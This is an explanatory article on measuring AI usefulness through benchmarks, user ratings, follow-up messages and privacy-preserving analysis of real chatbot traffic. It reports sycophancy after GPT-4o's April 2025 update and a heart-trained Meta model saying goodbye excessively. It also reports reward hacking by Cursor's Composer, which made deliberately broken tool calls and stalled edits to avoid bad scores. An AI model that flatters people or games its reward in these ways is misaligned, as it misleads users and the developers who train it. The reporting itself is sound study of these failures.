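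A shared trend also doesn't prove that work on one skill improves another. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on every skill separately because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations, but a developer who optimises for the wrong mix is protected only if the deep explanation is right. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score highly. Models that score highly on it are strong at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. The component is only borderline significant, but the complaints about GPT-5.2's writing are also consistent with the contingent explanation.

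Correlations between benchmarks also can't show how well any one benchmark predicts performance in use. Several studies of programming have compared benchmarks with rankings closer to real work. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by programmers' preferences during live coding, *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests edits that people requested in real projects, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects votes on code that users can run.

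| Ranking | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |
| Copilot Arena | Most fixed benchmarks | 0.1 or less |
| EDIT-Bench | SWE-bench, software repairs | 0.32 |
| EDIT-Bench | Aider Polyglot, code editing | 0.24 |
| EDIT-Bench | Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.11 |
| BigCodeArena | Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.68 |
| BigCodeArena | BigCodeBench, Python tasks | 0.43 |

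Most of these correlations are well below Epoch AI's median, even though all the comparisons are within programming. The format of the request may matter as much as the subject. EDIT-Bench always supplies code to change, whereas most coding questions on Chatbot Arena contain no code. But the individual correlations are imprecise. Copilot Arena covers only ten models, so a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

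Outside programming, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that two multilingual benchmarks had slight to moderate negative correlations with Chatbot Arena scores. One correlated at 0.83 with an English test of knowledge, which suggests it measures knowledge more than command of other languages. A test in which models translate text into another language and back correlated with Arena scores at 0.94. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests of common sense with practical tasks and found that models typically moved six or seven places between the two rankings. Many of its models date from 2022 and 2023, so the result may not apply to current ones.

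People who use the same site may also disagree about which model is best. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. Their average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo ratings, which update after each comparison, and 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods used the same votes, so much of the difference must come from the calculation rather than people's preferences. The users averaged 59 prompts each across about 20 models, so each model appeared around six times per user, which is too few for a reliable personal ranking.

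*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) proposes learning a weight for each test item so that the benchmark reproduces people's rankings of known models and predicts their rankings of new ones. This could correct a poor mix without counting live requests, but any bias in the preferences would carry over to the benchmark. For example, a benchmark reweighted to match Chatbot Arena would favour models that suit that site's visitors.

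Two benchmarks can correlate highly across all models and still often rank the few that a developer is choosing between in different orders. Even with a rank correlation of 0.68, they order roughly a quarter of all pairs differently, if their scores are jointly normal. These are mostly pairs of models that are close in general ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 73% of the variance in each benchmark and unrelated strengths account for the rest, so the scores have a correlation of 0.73. Among candidates whose general ability has half the standard deviation, but whose other strengths vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.40. With a quarter of the standard deviation, it falls to 0.14. The mix therefore matters little when a developer compares models released years apart, but it can decide the choice between checkpoints from the same training run.

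## When live user feedback becomes the target

A developer who trains on live traffic avoids several of the problems described so far. The requests arrive in their real proportions and context, and new data reflect changes in use. But the developer still has to train on something users do, such as clicking a thumbs-up button, rather than on usefulness itself. Few users click, those who do are not typical, and people sometimes approve of answers that don't help them.

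### Who leaves a rating

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages.

Small numbers would matter less if raters were a random sample. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is then

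qa / (qa + (1 − q)b),

which equals q only if a and b are equal. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true satisfaction rate of 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating. The 83% comes from a correction of the ratings, though, and not from a separate check of the replies.

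If people rate some topics more often than others, weighting each topic can correct the average. The weights don't correct for dissatisfied users being more likely to rate than satisfied users within a topic. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user gives a thumbs-up, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user gives a thumbs-down. The developer observes only the thumbs-up rate, qa, and the thumbs-down rate, (1 − q)b, and cannot recover three unknowns from two rates. Suppose 0.2% of replies get a thumbs-up and 0.4% a thumbs-down. Then q could be 50%, with a = 0.4% and b = 0.8%, or 90%, with a at about 0.22% and b = 4%.

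Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on a public data set, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they gave it rough information about how readily users click, but similar methods without that information were wrong by 22 to 33 points. The correction therefore depends on what the developer already knows about users' clicking, and would be inaccurate if the developer assumed wrongly.

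Surveys can also attract unusual users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4% of people who finished a survey about chatbots used them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated it.

Training on thumbs-ups can go wrong because the number per reply, qa, rises if the model satisfies more people, but also if it only makes satisfied people more likely to click.

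### Approval and later benefit

Even if everyone left a rating, they would do so before finding out whether the advice was good. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a dispute in which an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or did not. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

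In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore have favoured sycophancy. People who received sycophantic replies were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the hypothetical dispute and 10% in the real one. The second experiment does not prove that the advice was bad, because nobody established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. It also measured only what people intended to do.

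A month-long trial found a similar gap between immediate and lasting effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with users to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more, but this advantage shrank over time, and people's psychosocial health did not improve.

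*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The study used Claude to flag conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution theory or scripting every message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, consistently across subject areas. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret. Users may therefore penalise only the harms they notice. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

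A reward signal does not have to reproduce this preference. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited such behaviour. For each prompt, they used one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer, to choose the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of harmful ones much.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes having evaluators rate advice after they see a simulated outcome, such as whether a recommended product met the buyer's needs. This removes the incentive to make a bad purchase sound good, provided the simulation predicts the outcome correctly.

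### From a heart to a change in behaviour

Meta's work on heart reactions documents each step from a user's click to a changed model. Han and colleagues collected a million replies from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They trained a model to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They treated replies without a heart as negative examples, even though most satisfied users never click.

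The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one the heart predictor scored highest. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety on other prompts. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They compared the three models in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per model.

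| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is far too large to be noise. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because the researchers calculated its p-value of 0.034 as if every prompt were independent, but they assigned models by user, and one user can send many prompts.

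Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

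These farewells explain little of the gain. If a farewell still doubled the chance of a heart, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% would produce only about 2% more hearts. Most of the rise probably came from the warmer tone, which users apparently liked. Hearts also had some connection with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, that user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. But the test did not measure whether people received better help, and the score based on annotators' judgements of helpfulness fell.

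The heart predictor had closely tracked live results for ten earlier models, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts. When Meta did train models to earn them, the most heavily trained one learned to say goodbye too often. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts a lower weight in training, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness.

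### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. An April 2025 update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch.

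The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

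OpenAI observed that the update was more sycophantic and that its tests had missed this, but it was less certain of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed, and it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither statement reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this explanation.

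The proposed mechanism is plausible because a new signal can outweigh an old one that has not changed. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on both. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.90. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1.

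Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict clicks and that the language model then learned to exploit the reward model. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, but a developer can ask paid annotators to judge answers to other people's prompts.

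*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Four employees said that people in an A/B test were more likely to return each day to the version OpenAI chose.

The article and OpenAI's account differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the article cites three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. The article also reports that the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, the thumbs signal added in April cannot fully explain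 the sycophancy.

Lambert says the update may have been a better assistant for most requests, failing only at personal reflection and debate. The favourable A/B test is consistent with this, since relationships and personal reflection made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

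After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality issues, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### What follow-up messages reveal

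Users who never click a feedback button still react to answers in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They counted praise as positive feedback, while negative feedback included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and asking for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and most of it was negative.

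Nam and colleagues found feedback in only about 8% of turns at Google, because they counted positive and negative sentiment but not neutral corrections. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Developers whose messages were more positive were slightly more likely to keep using the assistant over the next four weeks, with a correlation of 0.15. The messages are useful for finding failures, but a developer's average sentiment only weakly predicts whether they will keep using the assistant.

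Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users who praised a model were trying to get past its safety training and encouraging it to continue with a harmful task.

Labelling errors add more noise. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. To test feedback as a training signal, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 conversations per method and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on those answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat data.

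| Training answers from GPT-4o-mini | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten answers that address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench than training on new answers to random requests. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the actual requests less closely. Another of their tests, on LMSYS-Chat-1M, supports this explanation. A reward model scored the rewritten answer above a new one 48% of the time when it was given the user's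 complaint, but only 19% when it was given just the original request. A follow-up often adds a new requirement, and an answer that meets it in advance may not suit other people who make the same request.

Other ways of using follow-ups may work better. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) pairs each rewritten answer with the original so that the model learns from the difference, and ranks answers using a profile of the user's past conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher, comparing how it would answer with and without the user's next message. Training on WildChat this way improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks without reducing other abilities. These gains show that noisy conversations can contain a usable signal, but the benchmarks are still offline proxies for real use.

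### Training on live coding sessions

Programming gives developers a more complete signal, because the software can record what happens to each suggestion. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses this to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

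0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and updates the model. Each round takes about two hours or less. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

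Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that edits code on request, on users' reactions to its work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours and includes offline tests for regressions before each release. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to the reward, although code that a programmer keeps is better evidence of usefulness than a heart.

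Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor initially discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model thus created selection bias by influencing which of its attempts were scored. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Tab's reward similarly makes it worthwhile to make no suggestion, but Composer is supposed to act when a user asks it to change code. Cursor noticed that Composer was making edits less often and changed the reward.

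Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training because real users object when their work doesn't get done. Their argument is more convincing for broken edits than for flattery, which many people rate highly. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects responses to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

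## Measuring private usage

Cursor and OpenAI can learn from users' reactions because they hold the conversations. Outsiders don't, and companies also restrict what their own researchers may read because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' plans. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that outside researchers must choose between analyses that answer the company's questions and public logs that skew towards casual use. In Situational Intelligence's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says there is "no independent source to corroborate" companies' usage reports.

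### From conversations to percentages

To comply with the restriction on reading messages, companies use language models to classify them. In the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, an internal tool called Privacy Filter, which is based on a language model, first removed identifying information from the sampled messages. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then assigned each message a label from a fixed list, such as 24 topics or 333 work activities, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers received only the labels and counted them.

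The earlier messages are necessary because many messages mean little on their own. One of the study's invented examples is "10 more", which follows a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Labelling whole conversations would often mix subjects together. David Deming, who worked on the study, explains in the newsletter forklightning that many people keep a single endless conversation that jumps between subjects.

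The researchers also set a minimum group size of 100 users when they compared usage across occupations. An outside partner held the employment data and released only totals for groups that met this minimum. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, the partner would have suppressed that group or merged it into a broader one, such as medical professionals.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, which doesn't need a list of topics in advance. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. Software then turns the summaries into vectors and groups similar ones. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.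 Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

A fixed list is better for tracking known categories over time, while open-ended grouping can find uses that nobody thought to list. Using Clio, for example, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. For this safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

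The safeguards seem to work well against ordinary attempts to identify people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic was about to publish and could not. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, though, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats and a local copy of Clio to show that layered safeguards without a formal guarantee can leak private details. Anthropic considers such an attack on its real system possible but very impractical.

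### Errors in the labels

A model's labels can be wrong, and privacy rules make the mistakes hard to find. Chatterji and colleagues therefore checked their labels against human ones on public WildChat conversations. Chatterji and colleagues used 149 conversations for this, and the human labellers often disagreed with one another. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

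which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For topics, κ was 0.46. If chance agreement was 20%, people chose the same topic about 57% of the time. For whether a user seemed satisfied, κ was only 0.13, so that label deserves much less trust.

Errors in individual labels partly cancel in a total, but not completely. Let p be the true share of messages in a category, s the chance that the model recognises a message that belongs there, and f the chance that it wrongly includes one that doesn't. The reported share is then

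ps + (1 − p)f.

Classification errors distort the shares of rare categories most, because nearly all messages are outside those categories and could be included by mistake. ChatGPT's reported share for relationships and personal reflection was 1.9%. If the classifier catches 90% of the messages that belong in the category and wrongly includes none, the true share is 2.1%. If it also wrongly includes 1.5% of all other messages, the true share is only 0.45%, and most of the messages counted in the category don't belong there. A check on 149 conversations is too small to distinguish these cases, because even if it found no false inclusions, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 2%. For a category with a reported share of 24%, the choice between the same two assumptions makes little difference, since they give true shares of 26.7% and 25.4%.

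Measured trends are more reliable than measured levels if the error rates stay constant. A true change of 25 percentage points appears as 25 × (s − f), where s is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. If s is 90% and f is 10%, the measured change is 20 points, which is too small but in the right direction. A developer who knows s and f can also calculate the true share from the measured one, provided they measured both rates on the same kind of traffic.

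Clio is difficult to validate on data that resembles the private conversations it analyses. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it placed 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Conversations that a model writes to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones. WildChat's conversations come from real users, but the mix differs from Claude's. Anthropic let three outside teams test their questions on WildChat first, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. A validation set is also an offline proxy for real use, so it can mislead in the same way as a benchmark.

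The wording of a question can create a finding. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. Clio's instructions also slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear, so "uncritical sycophancy" may refer to simple agreement. The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's mood. Group sizes are also unstable, because two runs divide the same data differently and each conversation can join only one group, although about 10% cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed categories with a "nothing notable" option to measure prevalence, and open-ended groups to find out what each category contains.

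### Differential privacy

Even with better labelling, a minimum group size can fail to protect someone's privacy if a company reports exact counts. Suppose the minimum is 100, and the company reports that exactly 108 people in a group asked about bankruptcy. Someone who already knows whether each person other than Ana asked, and counts 107 who did, can work out that Ana asked too.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E,

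Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Delta (δ) allows a small exception to the limit, and is zero in the simplest methods. One such method adds noise to a count, using a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The table shows the effects of this method when each person contributes one record. The middle column applies to an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana is in the count.

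| ε | Highest the suspicion can rise | 95% range of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | ±75 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | ±30 |
| 1 | 73% | ±3 |
| 2 | 88% | ±1.5 |

At ε = 0.1, the company might report 96 or 125 instead of 108, and either number would be almost as likely without Ana. The same noise would make it impossible to tell a use with eight people from one with none, but a count of 80,000 people would be off by less than 0.04%. Since the noise doesn't grow with the data, a company can reveal rarer uses by analysing more conversations, but can never report reliably on a handful of people without weakening their privacy.

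OpenAI adds noise to its Signals figures. In the methodology notes for the first version, OpenAI sets ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages that the sampled users sent in the period. One message could affect 21 published breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so its greatest total effect is Δ = 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. The noise is normally distributed, and its standard deviation σ has to satisfy

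Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

OpenAI could add less noise than this implies because it analysed only 100,000 messages a month, so any particular message was very unlikely to be included. If s is now the fraction of messages sampled, the formula can use δ/s in place of δ, and in place of ε the larger value

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s).

At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, s would be about 1.3 in a million and ε′ about 15. The noise would have a standard deviation of two or three messages. A topic with a 2% share has about 2,000 messages in the sample, and random sampling alone gives that count a standard deviation of 44. Rare uses are therefore hard to see in Signals mainly because the sample is small, and the added noise makes little difference.

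The formal guarantee also protects only one message at a time, although OpenAI (2026) describes the noise as guaranteeing that nobody can reverse-engineer the underlying data. For someone who sent ten messages about the same illness, the combined limit can be as high as ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful. In practice, sampling makes it unlikely that even two of the ten are in the data.

Noise is easy to add to a count but not to a written description. Google's Urania system solves this by turning conversations into counts of keywords:

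1. A differentially private method finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips those below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200.
4. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
5. A language model writes the description from those keywords, without access to the conversations.

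The ε for the whole process is the sum of the ε values for grouping, sizes and keywords. Unlike Clio's protection, this guarantee doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names. However, the descriptions lose detail because they can contain only what the keywords convey. Liu and colleagues also considered taking the keywords from public conversations, which uses none of the privacy allowance but may miss subjects that appear only in private ones.

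Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. This is a very strong privacy guarantee, and such a large sample can tolerate a lot of noise. However, they removed conversations that were hard to categorise, and kept recreational groups only if they matched trends already known from the press, social media or blogs. The results can therefore show how people make different kinds of image, but not each kind's share of all image requests.

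Google also analyses data from phones, using a method described in Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. A phone encrypts the data it uploads and specifies which processing steps the server may carry out. Secure hardware runs those steps and releases only results with differential privacy for each user, a stronger guarantee than differential privacy for each message. Google has applied this method to its Recorder app. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* suggests using such methods to measure real error rates, such as how often people ignore suggested replies that are correct but socially awkward. The methods would then help measure quality as well as the mix of requests.

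### Synthetic text that resembles private text

Usage shares measure how common each kind of request is, but a test or training set also needs text. Developers can generate artificial text that resembles what people write. In an early example from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a public language model to produce text like the messages people type on phones, then trained a small model on it to predict the next word. Its accuracy on real user data was 19.0% and 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained on standard public text. The final keyboard model also beat the previous approach in production A/B tests. These results are unusually direct because they come from real users, but predicting the next word on a keyboard is a much narrower task than answering a chatbot's users.

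*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used feedback from private text to refine synthetic samples. A server sends the samples to people's devices, and each device votes for those closest to its owner's text. The server adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the popular samples, has a language model write variations on them, and repeats the process. In April 2025, Apple described a similar method for email. Devices whose owners had agreed to share analytics compared synthetic messages with a few recent emails, and Apple used differential privacy to learn which messages the devices chose most often.

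The votes select realistic text and also estimate how common each kind of text is, so a developer could use them as importance weights for a test set. But a device has to vote for the closest synthetic sample even when none is close. If no sample concerns a tax appeal, people who write about tax appeals add votes to some other subject. Even if a rare subject had its own sample, noise would hide the few votes it received. Synthetic text is therefore more likely to match common uses than unusual ones.

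### Who is missing

All of these methods describe only the conversations that enter the analysis. Let m be the share of live traffic left out, p_in the share of some use in the traffic that remains, and p_out its share in the missing traffic. The true share is

p = (1 − m)p_in + m p_out,

so the error is m(p_in − p_out). Suppose a company leaves out 20% of traffic, and advice on legal disputes makes up 5% of the rest but 30% of the missing part. The true share is 10%. A perfect classifier applied to a million messages would report 5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 points either way, and would miss half of this use. If the company knew nothing about the missing messages, it could conclude only that the true share was between 4% and 24%.

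The ChatGPT samples leave out conversations from people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats in their work on forecasting. People probably choose these settings more often when they discuss something sensitive, so the remaining data may underrepresent sensitive subjects. Deleted conversations are missing too, and people may be more likely to delete embarrassing or failed ones. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded banned accounts, which probably removes a disproportionate share of misuse.

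These omissions affect even figures that seem to cover everyone. OpenAI's estimate of 716 million work messages a day in June 2025 multiplies an exact message total for all consumer plans by the 27% share of messages that were work-related in the restricted sample. The estimate is right only if work makes up about the same share of the excluded consumers' messages.

Leaving out business accounts creates a more predictable bias, since those accounts will contain more work-related use. Clio's published study left out Anthropic's business and API customers, and so did the outside teams' studies in 2026. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A test set based on that sample could suit individual programmers but fail to represent companies with large private codebases.

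People who run a model on their own computers usually leave no record with its developer. Measurements of how people use a downloadable model can therefore miss them, because the developer may see only the requests that go through its own service. These users also matter to any claim about how people use language models in general. Their absence doesn't bias a test of ChatGPT, because they aren't part of its live traffic.

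Weighting can correct some of this. A company that knows how many messages come from each country or plan can give more weight to groups with many exclusions. This works only if, within each group, the people who opted out resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful when they opted out for privacy.

### Routes for outside researchers

Outside researchers can now use company data to answer some of their own questions. In the spring of 2026, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the teams totals and descriptions. Under its agreements, Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block inconvenient findings. It altered or removed groups covering between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations. The teams could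 choose their questions but couldn't check Claude's labels against the text, and Anthropic found the process slow and demanding to run. OpenAI instead publishes tables that anyone can reuse, most recently in Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, but outsiders can use only the breakdowns OpenAI has chosen.

Researchers can study publicly shared conversations without the company's cooperation. According to notes by aritang, The Washington Post analysed 47,000 English ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive, and people classified a random 500 by topic. Readers can check the labels against the conversations, but the sample contains only conversations that someone shared, and many include highly personal information.

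Donated histories give researchers the text with each person's agreement. Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors supplied long records, so researchers can follow changes in one person's use and check labels directly. The records could also include people who had opted out of training, whom OpenAI's own studies omit. But the donors were not typical users, and 300 people are too few to study rare uses. If 1% of people use a chatbot for some purpose, a sample of 300 would include about three.

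Rutgers University's opt-in panel of 73,852 people would contain about 740. A panel that large can measure rare uses and compare groups more precisely, though people who join may still differ from those who refuse. Asking members about their privacy settings could also help to measure the bias in company data. If a fifth had opted out of training, the panel would have nearly 15,000 of them to compare with the rest. The donated histories would include about 60, so an estimate that half of them used a chatbot for work would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points.

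## Building test sets from real traffic

A developer who has measured the live shares of different requests can use them to correct an existing test set without writing any new questions. If a category makes up a share p of live use and a share q of the test, each of its items gets the importance weight

w = p / q,

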